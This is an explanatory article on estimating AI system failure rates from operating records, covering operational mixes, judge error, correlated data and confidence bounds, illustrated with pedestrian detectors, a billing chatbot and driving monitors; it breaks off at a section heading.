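# Measuring AI performance statistically from operating data, and the limits for rare cases

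## What a performance profile is and why AI systems get a statistical one

A performance profile gives how often a system succeeds or fails at each of its functions, under each of the conditions in which people use it, and how uncertain those figures are. Engineers have long described machinery and conventional software this way. For artificial intelligence systems that learn their behaviour from data, such a profile is often the best description available, because nobody can tell what the finished model will do by inspecting it. Most of the figures come from operating records, such as the logs of a vehicle fleet or a chat service. These records are plentiful for common situations but sparse or absent for rare ones, and much of the subject concerns what anyone can claim about the rare ones.

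Take a camera-based pedestrian detector in a car. It receives images from a camera behind the windscreen and outputs the position of each person near the road, and a separate program uses those positions to decide whether to brake. Suppose the manufacturer has recorded one million occasions on which a person came within 40 metres of the car's path, and has established by independent means, such as a second sensor, whether the detector picked that person up in time. Part of the profile might then look like this (the figures are imaginary):

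| Condition | Encounters recorded | People missed | Misses per 10,000 encounters | Upper confidence bound, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, dry | 800,000 | 160 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Night, dry, street lighting | 199,000 | 199 | 10 | 11.2 |
| Night, rain, junction | 1,000 | 5 | 50 | 105 |
| Night, snow | 0 | 0 | unknown | unknown |

The upper confidence bound in the last column is a value that the true rate would exceed only rarely, given the data and some assumptions. In daylight it is close to the observed rate. At rainy junctions it is twice the observed rate because the estimate rests on only five misses. No bound can be calculated for snow.

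A complete profile would contain much more. False alarms need separate figures, and the natural measure is false alarms per hour of driving, because when the detector reports a person on an empty road there is no encounter to count. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the London consultancy Adelard for the UK's nuclear regulator, lists what anyone justifying the use of an AI component should know: its intended behaviour, the inputs on which it can run and those on which it should be right, what it does with data unlike its training data, every output it can produce, and how its behaviour may change over time. For the detector, this includes what happens when mud covers half the lens. Adelard also expects the required performance to vary with the operating environment and the type of error. A system that looks for structural defects in photographs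 might have to do better on large defects than on small ones, and its users might tolerate false alarms more readily than misses.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, set out three requirements: a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence. They add that a count of failures is not a rate until someone has recorded the exposure, meaning the amount of use over which the failures occurred. For example, we can't judge whether five missed pedestrians is a good or bad record without knowing that they occurred over 1,000 encounters.

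### Demands, failures and the failure probability

A demand is one occasion on which the system must do its task. For the detector it is an encounter with a pedestrian; for other systems it may be an image, a trip or a conversation. The operational profile is the probability distribution of demands and conditions in actual use, whereas a performance profile describes how well the system does its task. A failure occurs when the system does not provide the required service under the stated conditions. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes a failure from the procedure for deciding whether one occurred, which software testers call an oracle. The oracle may be a written rule, an automatic check or a human reviewer, and it can be wrong.

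The failure probability is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn from the operational profile. For a program that always gives the same response to the same demand, it is a sum over all possible demands:

p = Σ P(x) × F(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that the next demand is x, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. Zhao gives the formula for dangerous failures of a safety system, assuming that the configuration stays fixed and the oracle makes no mistakes.

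Suppose a car's detector meets only three kinds of demand in a town. Adults crossing in daylight make up 90 per cent of encounters, adults crossing under street lamps 9.9 per cent, and people pushing bicycles across unlit roads 0.1 per cent. The detector always handles the adults and always misses the people with bicycles. Its failure probability is 0.9 × 0 + 0.099 × 0 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.001, or one encounter in a thousand. If the same car, with the same software, is used in a rural district where people pushing bicycles across unlit roads make up 2 per cent of encounters, the failure probability is 0.02, twenty times as high.

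Real groups of demands are less uniform, since the detector will miss some people at rainy junctions and detect others, but the sum still works if F(x) is the fraction of failures within each group. For the three conditions with records in the table, the sum is 0.8 × 0.0002 + 0.199 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.005 = 0.000364, or 364 misses per million encounters. Rainy junctions contribute five of those misses. If the detector's miss rate there doubled, the total would rise to 369. Hardly anyone would notice that change in a single overall figure, which is the main reason for keeping the conditions separate. F(x) should also be a fraction for most language models, because they choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time.

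The weights can matter as much as the model. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9 per cent on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2 per cent on another. If nine in ten of a user's questions resemble the first set and the rest resemble the second, the formula gives a failure probability of about 13 per cent, compared with about 41 per cent if the proportions are reversed. These proportions are assumed, as were the evaluators' own mixtures of tasks, so neither number describes a real user. But the difference suggests that a model has no single failure rate until someone specifies how it will be used.

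### Why a fixed program gets a probability

Once the manufacturer has finished training the detector and frozen it, the detector is a fixed program, so if it gets an image wrong one day, it will get the same image wrong the next. One might object that probability therefore doesn't apply to it, because, unlike a roll of dice, the detector either works on a given image or does not.

Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, answered the objection for ordinary software. Nobody can predict with certainty which inputs will arrive, or knows which untried inputs would cause a failure (if they did, they could fix the program). Both uncertainties remain even when the program is deterministic, and probability is the way to express them. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, traces the confusion to engineers' habit of calling software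 failures "systematic". The word correctly describes how a fault produces a failure, since the same circumstances will always trigger it, but not the sequence of failures a user sees, which depends on when those circumstances happen to arise.

Each fault in a program is triggered by a fixed set of inputs. Some inputs occur often in use, while others occur once in a decade. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, define a fault's failure rate as the summed probability, per unit of time, of all the inputs that trigger it. A fault triggered by many rare inputs may therefore cause fewer failures than one triggered by a few common inputs. The rate thus depends on both the program and its surroundings, and Littlewood remarks that the reliability of the same operating system can differ greatly from site to site.

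Regulated industries have also set probabilistic targets for other software for decades. For instance, the software-based system that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England had to meet a requirement of no more than one failure per thousand demands.

### What learning from data changes

Even if ordinary programs also need probabilities, AI systems depend on statistics much more because less other evidence is available for them. Engineers who write conventional software for a nuclear plant start from a specification of what the program must do on every input. They design its parts to meet the specification, and reviewers can trace each requirement to the code that carries it out. Much of the case for trusting the program rests on this chain from specification to code, with testing as a check on it. Adelard argues that learned systems lack such a chain.

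It fails first at the specification. The requirement for a detector may be little more than "identify humans in an image". Nobody can expand that into a rule that covers a child half hidden by a parked van, a person in a carnival costume and a life-size figure on a poster. As Adelard points out, anyone who could state the expected behaviour for every input could probably build the function without AI. So developers collect images, pay people to mark the humans in them, and train a model to reproduce the marks. The training data take the place of the specification, and they may specify things that nobody intended. In one of Adelard's examples, a model meant to find anomalies in X-ray images instead learns to recognise a hospital's name printed on them, because most of the positive examples came from that hospital.

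The link from design to behaviour is missing as well. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the outputs fit the data, and an inspector usually can't identify any weight, or group of weights, as the part that deals with wheelchair users. The model's failures are still systematic in principle, but since nobody can characterise the inputs that lead to them, Adelard considers it "more practical to treat failures of the AI component as stochastic", or random. This is a consultancy's engineering judgement, not an experimental result. It is still hard to dispute, because it applies Littlewood and Strigini's argument about ordinary programs to a case where most of the alternatives to statistics are unavailable.

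Treating failures as random lets an engineer estimate how often the detector misses people, but the estimates give very little help in working out why it misses them or what to do about it. In conventional software, a programmer can often correct the faulty lines and leave the rest alone, and Bishop and Bloomfield's theory explicitly assumes that removing one fault does not change the failure rates of the others. There is no such guarantee when a model is retrained. Training on new images of cyclists changes the weights, which determine the response to every input, so the retrained detector may miss people whom the old one detected. Its failure rates therefore have to be measured again, as they would for a new system.

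The rates have to come from comparing what the model did with what it should have done, rather than from the model's own confidence scores. Many detectors attach such a score to each output, but Adelard advises against reading a score of 0.98 as a 2 per cent chance of error. It says that the scores are at best approximations and that there is little evidence of how they correspond to the probability of being right.

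### Finding faults and estimating how often they matter

People test systems for two purposes, which Zhao calls debug testing and acceptance testing, and the results of one are easily mistaken for those of the other. In debug testing, the tester looks for failures in order to find and remove their causes, and so deliberately picks hard, odd or suspicious cases. In acceptance testing, the tester draws cases that resemble real use and asks whether the system's failure probability is low enough. Zhao compares the two to driving lessons and the driving test. A good instructor spends the lesson on whatever the pupil does worst, so the number of mistakes in that lesson is a poor measure of the pupil's everyday driving.

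In 1984, Adams published an analysis of problem reports on nine large IBM software products that showed how far the number of faults can diverge from the frequency of failures. It remains one of the few such studies with usage data, which Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, attributes to IBM's practice of charging customers by machine usage. Adams sorted the faults by how often each would appear. In the figures that Littlewood reprints, between 31 and 34 per cent of the faults in every product were in the rarest class, each appearing about once in 5,000 years of use. Faults that appeared about once in five years made up between 0.3 and 1.5 per cent.

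Zhao illustrates what this means for repairs with a deliberately simple example in which the failure rates of separate faults add up. Removing 100 of the 5,000-year faults lowers the failure rate by 100 ÷ 5,000 = 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single five-year fault lowers it by 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2, which is ten times as much. A program with many faults may therefore be more reliable than one with few.

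Rare faults still matter because many machines may be running at once. Five thousand machines running all year would together encounter a given 5,000-year fault about once a year, and a car maker may have far more vehicles than that on the road. Adams's rates also don't account for harm. A fault that garbles a printed report every five years is a nuisance, but one that prevents a car's braking system from detecting a pedestrian could be intolerable at a much lower rate. Zhao therefore allows separate claims for different categories of severity.

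The pedestrian detector illustrates the difference between the two kinds of test. Suppose an engineer collects 2,000 of the most difficult night scenes in the archive and the detector misses someone in 300 of them. The engineer learns a great deal about where the detector is weak, but the 15 per cent miss rate is far above its failure probability in ordinary driving. Suppose instead that the 2,000 encounters are drawn at random from ordinary driving. At the rates in the table, they would contain fewer than one miss on average, so the test would provide some information about everyday performance but almost none about the detector's weaknesses. Public benchmarks, the standard question sets on which developers compare AI models, mostly resemble the set of difficult scenes. Their designers choose tasks that separate good models from better ones, and, as Pan and colleagues stress, average accuracy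 on such a set measures capability, not reliability in use.

A profile based on real use faces two problems, missing cases and opacity. Records of ordinary operation contain few examples of unusual events and sometimes none, as with snow in the table. Engineers also cannot tell from a model's internals how it will respond to a given input. They might be able to infer how a machine they understood would behave in snow from how it behaves in rain, but they have no secure basis for doing this with a learned detector.

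## Defining the claim and preparing the operating records

The table of pedestrian encounters assumes decisions about when an encounter begins, how late a detection can come before it counts as a miss, and which version of the detector produced the million outcomes. Different decisions would have given different rates from the same drives. An assessor therefore needs to write the claim first and then check whether the records can support it, because engineers often keep logs for other purposes and leave out details the claim depends on.

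### Writing the claim

Zhao works through an invented example of a customer-support service built on a language model. The service reads a summary of the customer's account and the company's policy documents, answers questions about bills, and can recommend passing a case to a human. It can't change the account. The claim is that the company should accept version v of the service for one billing-dispute conversation only if the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure is below 2.5 per cent. The claim applies to a stated population of customers and a stated period.

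The population matters because firms with dozens of sites will bring different disputes from households, and may want different things from an answer. Zhao warns against confusing the people who use the service with the people who judge it. Paid reviewers may have quite different ideas from customers about what makes a reply acceptable.

A demand in this example is a whole conversation. It starts when a customer raises a new dispute and ends when the service gives an adequate answer or recommends escalation, the customer gives up, or the conversation reaches a preset limit. The choice of unit can determine whether the failure rate is under 2.5 per cent. If 100 conversations contain 20 replies each, and five of them each contain one seriously wrong reply, the failure rate is 0.25 per cent per reply but 5 per cent per conversation.

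The claim also has to cover what the service carries over from one conversation to the next. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's reliability as the probability that it completes a given number of future tasks without failure, and assumes that each task starts in a fresh session. If every billing conversation starts afresh and has a 2.5 per cent chance of serious failure, the chance of 100 in a row without one is 0.975 to the power of 100, or about 8 per cent. This calculation would not hold for a service that remembers earlier conversations. When the same researchers put 299 reading questions to a model in one continuous session, the retained text grew to about 200 kilobytes, so the model received far more earlier text with the last question than with the first.

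Zhao counts any failure at level three or above on a severity scale as serious. Examples are materially wrong advice about a bill, disclosure of private account information, and telling a customer that a dispute is resolved when it is not. A clumsy sentence would fall below that level. Escalation is harder to classify. Pan and colleagues would count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the case to a person, whereas Zhao leaves the decision to whoever writes the claim. A service that escalated every dispute would almost never commit a serious failure but would be useless, so the company would need a second claim about how often customers get an answer.

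An overall accuracy score doesn't show whether a model avoided the remaining questions or answered them wrongly. Zhou and colleagues, whose study Zhao cites, sorted the responses of several older model families into correct, avoidant and incorrect. The versions trained to follow instructions were correct more often, but they also avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that looked plausible.

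The success rate depends on what counts as success, even when a computer can check the answer. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 257 basic programming tasks. It passed 47.1 per cent of them when only its first solution counted and 49.4 per cent when any of three solutions could pass. The second figure is relevant only to a user who would run all three programs and pick the one that works.

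The version in the claim has to identify more than the model. Zhao includes the company's standing instructions to the model, the text generation settings, document retrieval, filters, permissions, and request routing. Replacing a policy document, for example, may change the answers even if the model stays the same. The severity scale and the procedure for judging conversations need their own version numbers. Otherwise, if the measured failure rate rises, nobody will know whether the service got worse or the reviewers got stricter.

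The 2.5 per cent in the threshold is the limit on the service's failure probability, while the 95 per cent describes the method of assessment. If the assessor repeated the assessment many times with new samples, the calculated upper bound would fall below the true failure probability in no more than about one assessment in twenty. In Zhao's illustration, the estimated failure probability is 1.8 per cent, which is under the limit, but the upper bound is 2.9 per cent, so the company should not accept the service. This does not prove that the service is too unreliable. A larger sample might bring the bound below 2.5 per cent, depending on how many failures it contained.

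Zhao made up the figure of 2.5 per cent. A real figure should depend on what the larger system requires and on its safeguards and means of recovery. For example, a company whose staff check every disputed bill before anyone pays might tolerate more wrong advice than one whose customers act on the advice alone.

### How the mix of use changes the answer

The two GPT-4o scores used to illustrate the weights in the previous section come from the study by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues. The higher score is for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the lower is for RACE-H, a set of multiple-choice reading questions for high-school pupils. The researchers also tested other models on both sets, so the table below can show how much the mix matters for each model. Its last two columns are weighted averages for two illustrative mixes.

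| Model | BoolQ | RACE-H | 80% BoolQ, 20% RACE-H | 20% BoolQ, 80% RACE-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 55.2% | 83.8% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.0% | 82.0% | 87.6% | 83.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.0% | 84.0% | 88.8% | 85.2% |

GPT-4o's success rate falls by more than 21 percentage points between the two mixes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by less than four. The mix can also change which model is the better choice. On these scores GPT-4o beats its smaller sibling only if more than about 93 per cent of the questions resemble BoolQ. (It is odd that the larger model did so much worse on RACE-H, and the scoring procedure may have had something to do with it.)

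The study's calculations give RACE-H a weight of 10, 51.7 or 90 per cent. The middle figure reflects the relative sizes of the two data sets. The researchers say that such a proxy would not be suitable for a real deployment. The number of questions in a test set is unrelated to how often customers ask them. Records of actual use are a better source, though they may contain few examples from small groups of users. Where nobody can justify a precise mix, Zhao suggests repeating the calculation across a range of plausible mixes. For GPT-4o, an assessor who knew only that the true mix lay between the two in the table would have to report a success rate of 62 to 84 per cent. A larger test would reduce the sampling error in each of the two scores but would not narrow that range.

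The mix includes how people phrase a request as well as what they ask for. Sclar and colleagues, also cited by Zhao, found that changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning moved the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, by as much as 76 percentage points. That is an extreme case from a search over formats, and it doesn't measure how often users would encounter the bad ones. Still, testing only one tidy version of each billing question could give a misleading result.

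### Recording exposure and context

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads in California report their mileage and their disengagements, which occur when a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed four companies' reports from December 2017 to November 2019. Zoox had 0.593 disengagements per 1,000 miles, about seven times Waymo's rate of 0.083, although Zoox had only 58 disengagements in total and Waymo had 224. Those rates imply that Waymo had driven about 2.7 million miles and Zoox fewer than 100,000.

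These rates still don't rank the cars by safety. Many disengagements depend on a human's decision to take over, so a dangerous manoeuvre that nobody interrupted does not appear in the data, and the companies did not all drive the same routes. The mileage does make it possible to calculate a rate, but collections of AI incidents usually have no equivalent measure of use. Pan and colleagues mention the tribunal case over Air Canada's chatbot, which had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The case shows that the chatbot could fail in this way, but estimating how often it did would require knowing how many passengers had asked it about those fares. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident reports to classify causes, not to calculate rates.

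For the billing service, exposure means every conversation that fits the definition of a demand, including those that customers abandoned or that nobody complained about. For an AI agent that uses software tools, Pan and colleagues suggest measuring exposure in hours of work or tool calls. They would link each record to the system's configuration, the information it retrieved, the tools it used, the permissions it had, any human intervention, and the effects outside the system. They add that no field repository yet combines AI agent failures with exposure and context in this way.

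A record also has to keep enough of the input for someone to work out later what the system should have done. If the billing log keeps only the text of the conversation, a reviewer six months later cannot tell whether the service quoted the right late fee, because the account has changed and the company has rewritten its policy. The log should include the account summary and the policy text as they stood at the time. This conflicts with privacy, because most of the details needed to check a billing answer are about the customer.

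Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give an example of such a record for a driving monitor. The car's main software plans its next movements, and a separate monitor checks each plan and either allows it or intervenes. One demand is one such decision, not a single camera image or radar reading. For each decision, the log holds the monitor's output, the software version, the driving conditions, and a synchronised trace of the monitor's inputs (the car's state, the tracks of nearby objects, and the plan).

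The assessor can use the conditions to select a narrow set of decisions for the claim. One example is urban driving on a dry day, at a junction with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with version 5.2 of the software. Successive decisions may move in and out of this set as the car speeds up or slows down. Logging in this much detail is expensive but has been done. In an American field trial of connected-vehicle warning systems, researchers recorded vehicle and sensor data ten times a second together with video, and analysts later added the lighting, weather, road layout and manoeuvre.

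### Establishing what the system should have done

The monitor's output shows only what it did. To find out whether it was right, Salako and Muhammad apply a rule fixed in advance. For example, the rule could be that an intervention was necessary if continuing the plan would have violated a specified safety condition. The rule must not use the monitor's own score, because the monitor would then be judged by its own output.

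When the monitor allows a plan and nothing else interferes, the assessor can judge that decision from the sensor records, which show whether the car came too close to something. An intervention changes what happens next, so the later records are not enough. If the car brakes and nobody is hurt, braking may have prevented a collision, or there may never have been any danger. The assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, starting from the data logged before it.

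Researchers have done this in two ways. Terrosi and colleagues recorded simulated drives without a safety monitor, then replayed them with the monitor switched on, so they could see both outcomes. Schwall and colleagues worked with data from public roads, where only one outcome exists, and calculated the path the car would have taken, sometimes with a model of how other road users would have reacted. When such a model is used, the results depend on whether it is right. For example, a pedestrian who stopped because the car braked might also have stopped if it had not.

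Salako and Muhammad include an invented log extract. In one entry the car is 22.4 metres from an object and closing at 7.3 metres per second. The monitor intervenes, but the reconstruction indicates that the plan was safe, so this is a false alarm. Two entries later the car is 20.9 metres away and closing at the same speed. The monitor allows the plan, but later events show that it should have intervened, so this is a miss. Speed and distance are nearly the same in both entries, so an analyst who had only those two numbers could not explain why the right decision differed, or check that it did.

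The count of misses is somewhat more trustworthy than the count of false alarms. Every false alarm involves an intervention, so its label always depends on a reconstruction of what would have happened without it. A miss follows a decision to let the plan go ahead, and the record normally shows what happened next, unless, say, a safety driver took over. The billing service's records have a similar gap, because when it escalates a dispute, nobody sees the answer it would otherwise have given.

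### Errors in the judging

A person or a second language model has to judge whether a billing answer was materially wrong, because no sensor can establish this. Both kinds of judge make mistakes. People disagree about severity and overlook errors. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants missed some of the wrong answers, particularly on difficult questions. Model judges are cheap enough to grade every conversation, but Zhao lists several known biases. A model judge may give an answer higher marks because of its position in a comparison, because it is long, or because the same model wrote it.

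When serious failures are rare, a judge that looks accurate can still distort the rate badly. Let p be the true failure probability, s the share of failures that the judge catches, and f the share of acceptable conversations that it wrongly marks as failures. The rate in the log will be:

observed rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose the true failure rate, p, is 1.8 per cent, and the judge catches 80 per cent of failures but wrongly flags 2 per cent of acceptable conversations. The observed rate is then 0.018 × 0.8 + 0.982 × 0.02, or about 3.4 per cent, nearly twice the true rate. In a sample of 2,000 conversations, the judge would flag about 68, of which about 39 would be acceptable.

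An assessor who knows s and f can reverse the calculation, since p = (observed rate − f) ÷ (s − f). But the assessor has to know f very precisely. If the assessor knew only that f was between 1 and 3 per cent, the corrected estimate could be anywhere from about 3.0 per cent down to 0.5 per cent. That range includes the 2.5 per cent threshold, so the assessor could not tell from the log whether the service meets the requirement, however many conversations it contained.

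Estimates of s and f have to come from cases that experts have examined carefully. Zhao proposes that experts review a sample drawn from different groups of conversations, while rules or a model judge provide preliminary labels for the rest. The experts need to review unflagged conversations as well as flagged ones. In the example above, the judge misses about seven serious failures among 1,932 unflagged conversations, or one in 276. An expert who read 200 of those at random would have roughly an even chance of finding none, and might wrongly conclude that the judge catches every serious failure.

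Using several judges helps only with mistakes that they don't share. If three models all mark a fluent but wrong explanation of a late fee as correct, their agreement is falsely reassuring. Experts can be wrong too. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, points out that researchers who don't want to treat the human label as the truth can report how often the human and the machine agree. This agreement rate cannot replace a failure rate in a claim like Zhao's, because that claim requires a decision about what counts as wrong.

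Reports from users raise a different problem, because users choose which outcomes to report. A customer may complain at once about a rude reply. But if the service wrongly tells a customer that a dispute is settled, the customer has no reason to complain until the next bill arrives, and may then phone the company without mentioning the earlier conversation. Complaints can therefore be common for minor failures and rare for one of the three kinds that Zhao counts as serious. They are useful for finding failures, but to estimate a failure rate from them, an assessor would need to know how likely customers are to report each kind.

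### When the log leaves out the type of failure

After selecting the conditions and judging each decision, Salako and Muhammad use a synthetic log of 50,000 decisions by the driving monitor, with two false alarms, two misses and 49,996 correct decisions. They then ask what an assessor loses if the log records the four failures but not whether each was a false alarm or a miss.

The difference matters for safety, since a false alarm might mean unnecessary braking and a miss might mean a collision. More surprisingly, the missing types also affect a claim about the total failure probability, even though both kinds count equally in that total. This result comes from a method called conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the assessor chooses a prior, which is a probability distribution describing their beliefs about the failure probability before they see the operating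 data, and updates it with the record. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a few beliefs that they can justify, such as 90 per cent confidence that the monitor meets its design target. Many priors fit these beliefs. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after the update, and reports that confidence. This seems to leave the assessor little room to be too optimistic.

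In this scenario, the design target is a failure probability of about one in nine billion decisions, and the assessor wants 95 per cent confidence that the probability is below a somewhat looser limit. As long as the monitor never fails, it makes no difference whether the log distinguishes types of failure. If the monitor fails once after the assessor has reached 95 per cent confidence, confidence drops, and the assessor needs to work out how many further decisions without failure would restore it.

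The number of further successes needed to restore the assessor's confidence is finite if the log doesn't record the type. If the log does record it, the number depends on what the evidence shows about each type separately. The evidence may rule out a probability of exactly zero for either type, so that even a very good monitor must have some tiny chance of a miss and some tiny chance of a false alarm. In that case, after an initial run of about 900 billion correct decisions, the assessor who knows the type needs around 10 trillion more, roughly a thousand times as many as the assessor who doesn't. If the evidence shows only that the total probability can't be zero, no number of further successes will restore the confidence of the assessor who knows the type.

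The less detailed log leads to the more favourable conclusion in the last result because of the beliefs that the evidence leaves open. If only the total must be above zero, an assessor could believe that a monitor which meets its target never misses anything and that its few failures are all false alarms. One recorded miss would then prove that the monitor doesn't meet its target, and later successes could not change that. If the log records only "failure", the failure might have been a false alarm, so the same assessor can still believe that the monitor meets its target.

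The method's guarantee covers only the evidence the assessor enters. If the failures are untyped, the method finds the least favourable prior for an untyped failure, which may not be the least favourable one for a miss. For any given prior, the confidence that an untyped log supports is a weighted average of the confidence that each possible breakdown would support, so it can't be lower than the lowest of these. The assessor therefore calculates the result for every breakdown consistent with the log and keeps the lowest. Four untyped failures in 50,000 decisions would require five calculations, from four false alarms and no misses to no false alarms and four misses.

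Salako and Muhammad agree that assessors need not believe in a monitor that can never miss. They argue that if the evidence doesn't exclude such a monitor, any confidence that depends on excluding it has no support. To get a useful result from the remedy, the assessor needs evidence about each type of failure, such as the persistent miss rates of comparable detectors, because with a belief about the total alone, the lowest result is zero confidence as soon as a single failure has occurred. The run lengths are far beyond the 50,000 decisions in the log, and Salako and Muhammad describe their targets as illustrative. The scenario shows how the error arises and that it can be large, but not how large it would be for a real car. It also assumes that every label is right. With only two false alarms in the log, one faulty reconstruction would change their number by half.

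### Records that are not independent

If 2,000 replies from a chat service come from 100 conversations of 20 replies each, they provide less evidence than 2,000 independent replies would. Replies in the same conversation share a customer, an account and any early misunderstanding. Statisticians measure the loss of evidence with the design effect.

Let m be the number of replies in a conversation, p the probability that a reply fails, and ρ the correlation between the outcomes of two replies in the same conversation. If the replies were independent, the variance of the number of failures in a conversation would be m × p(1 − p). With correlation, each reply also shares some variation with the m − 1 others, which adds m(m − 1) × ρp(1 − p). The variance is therefore larger than in the independent case by the factor:

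design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 20 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. Dividing 2,000 by 4.8 gives an effective sample size of about 417, so the 2,000 replies carry about as much information as 417 independent ones. A confidence interval that ignored the correlation would be less than half as wide as it should be. A correlation of 0.2 is substantial when failures are rare. If 1.8 per cent of all replies fail, a reply's chance of failing rises to 0.018 + 0.2 × 0.982, or about 21 per cent, given that another reply in its conversation has failed.

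Measured correlations can be at least this high. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. The design effect correction does not suit the study's comparisons between models. Each model answered the same prompts, which makes those comparisons more precise, and applying the correction would make the results look less certain than they are.

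An assessor also can't calculate one effective sample size for a set of records and use it for every claim. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) gives an example where 1,000 rows of document data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median of a score, and about 621 for estimating its 95th percentile. For the billing service, the assessor has to use the correlation between serious failures, which could be quite different from the correlation between clumsy phrases, since those may run through a whole conversation.

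*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes putting the effective sample size into the standard formula for independent trials as a rough first step, and recommends a model in which the failure probability varies from group to group. Anglin found in simulations with several texts from each person that confidence intervals were accurate only after two corrections, one for the effective sample size and one for the degrees of freedom, which reflect how few independent sources the estimate of variation is based on.

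Judges' verdicts are also correlated. If a model judge grades the same reply ten times and the correlation between its verdicts is 0.6, the design effect is 6.4 and the ten verdicts count as fewer than two independent verdicts. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains how to measure this correlation. The analyst should calculate it separately for correct and incorrect replies, because a good judge accepts nearly all correct replies and rejects nearly all incorrect ones. In a combined sample, its verdicts on each reply would agree strongly just because it is accurate.

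Counting each conversation as one unit, as Zhao does, removes the correlation between replies but doesn't make the conversations independent. If someone uploads an outdated refund policy, every customer who asks about refunds that week may get the same wrong answer. One customer may also come back several times about the same bill. The records therefore need to identify the customer, the underlying incident and the documents the service retrieved, so that an analyst can group related conversations.

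Failures on the road clump in the same way. In the California data, Pan and colleagues found that Waymo's monthly disengagements varied about twice as much as independent events would. A calculation that ignored this suggested a slight improvement over the two years, but after allowing for the extra variation, they could not distinguish the trend from no change. Some of the dependence arises inside the vehicle. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a poor camera image can cause an error in detecting an object and then another in locating it. The log may show three errors without marking the second and third as consequences of the first.

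Dependence between decisions can weaken the evidence from even a failure-free record. Salako and Muhammad repeated their conservative calculation for an assessor who is not sure that successive decisions are independent. As the monitor accumulated decisions without failure, the assessor's confidence first rose and then fell, eventually towards zero. A reliable monitor would produce a very long run of successes, but a mediocre one could also do so on a long stretch of easy road.

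## Calculating a failure rate from operation

An assessor who has a clear claim and a log of correctly judged, independent demands can calculate an upper confidence bound with school algebra. Suppose the billing service fails seriously in exactly 2.5 per cent of conversations, the limit in Zhao's example. The chance that n conversations all avoid a serious failure is then 0.975 to the power of n, which is 22 per cent for 60 conversations and 4.9 per cent for 119. So if the service completes 119 conversations without a serious failure, either its failure probability is below 2.5 per cent or it has had a result with less than a one in twenty chance.

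### Bounds from a count of failures

The same reasoning works for any limit. Let p be the failure probability and n the number of demands. After n demands without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p for which:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. The shutdown software at Sizewell B has a limit of one failure per thousand demands, so showing that it meets this limit would take about 3,000 demands without a failure.

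If the system has failed, the assessor works out how likely it would be to fail so seldom. The probability of at most one failure in n demands is:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1)

The first term is the chance of no failures. The second is the chance of exactly one failure, which could have occurred on any of the n demands. Setting the sum equal to 0.05 gives a bound of about 4.74/n, and adding a term for two failures gives about 6.30/n. The results for the billing service are as follows.

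| Serious failures allowed | Upper bound | Conversations needed for a 2.5% limit | Chance that a service with a true rate of 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 119 | 55% |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 188 | 76% |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 250 | 87% |

The last column shows that a service with a failure rate one-fifth of the limit still has a 45 per cent chance of failing the shortest test, because one bad conversation among the 119 tested is enough to fail it. Longer tests cost more but reject fewer good services.

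The assessor should choose the row before starting. If the assessor runs 119 conversations, sees one failure and extends the test to 188, a service exactly at the limit has two chances to pass. It has a 4.9 per cent chance of no failures in the first 119 conversations, and a further 2.6 per cent chance of one failure in the first 119 and none in the next 69. The total is 7.5 per cent, so the assessor can no longer claim 95 per cent confidence.

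Miles and hours don't divide naturally into demands, and for these engineers use the Poisson distribution. Let m be the expected number of failures, which is the failure rate multiplied by the exposure. Cut the exposure into n short stretches, each with a probability m/n of containing a failure. The chance that none of them does is (1 − m/n)^n, which approaches e^(−m) as the stretches get shorter. Similar steps give the probability of exactly k failures:

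P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

The upper bound on m is the value at which the probability of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer is 5 per cent. With no failures, e^(−m) = 0.05, so the bound is 3.00. With one failure it is 4.74, and with two it is 6.30. These are the same numerators as before, because the two methods agree when failures are rare. With five failures the bound is 10.5, and dividing this by the 1,000 encounters at rainy junctions gives the bound of 105 per 10,000 in the pedestrian detector's table.

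### How many miles would show that a car is safe

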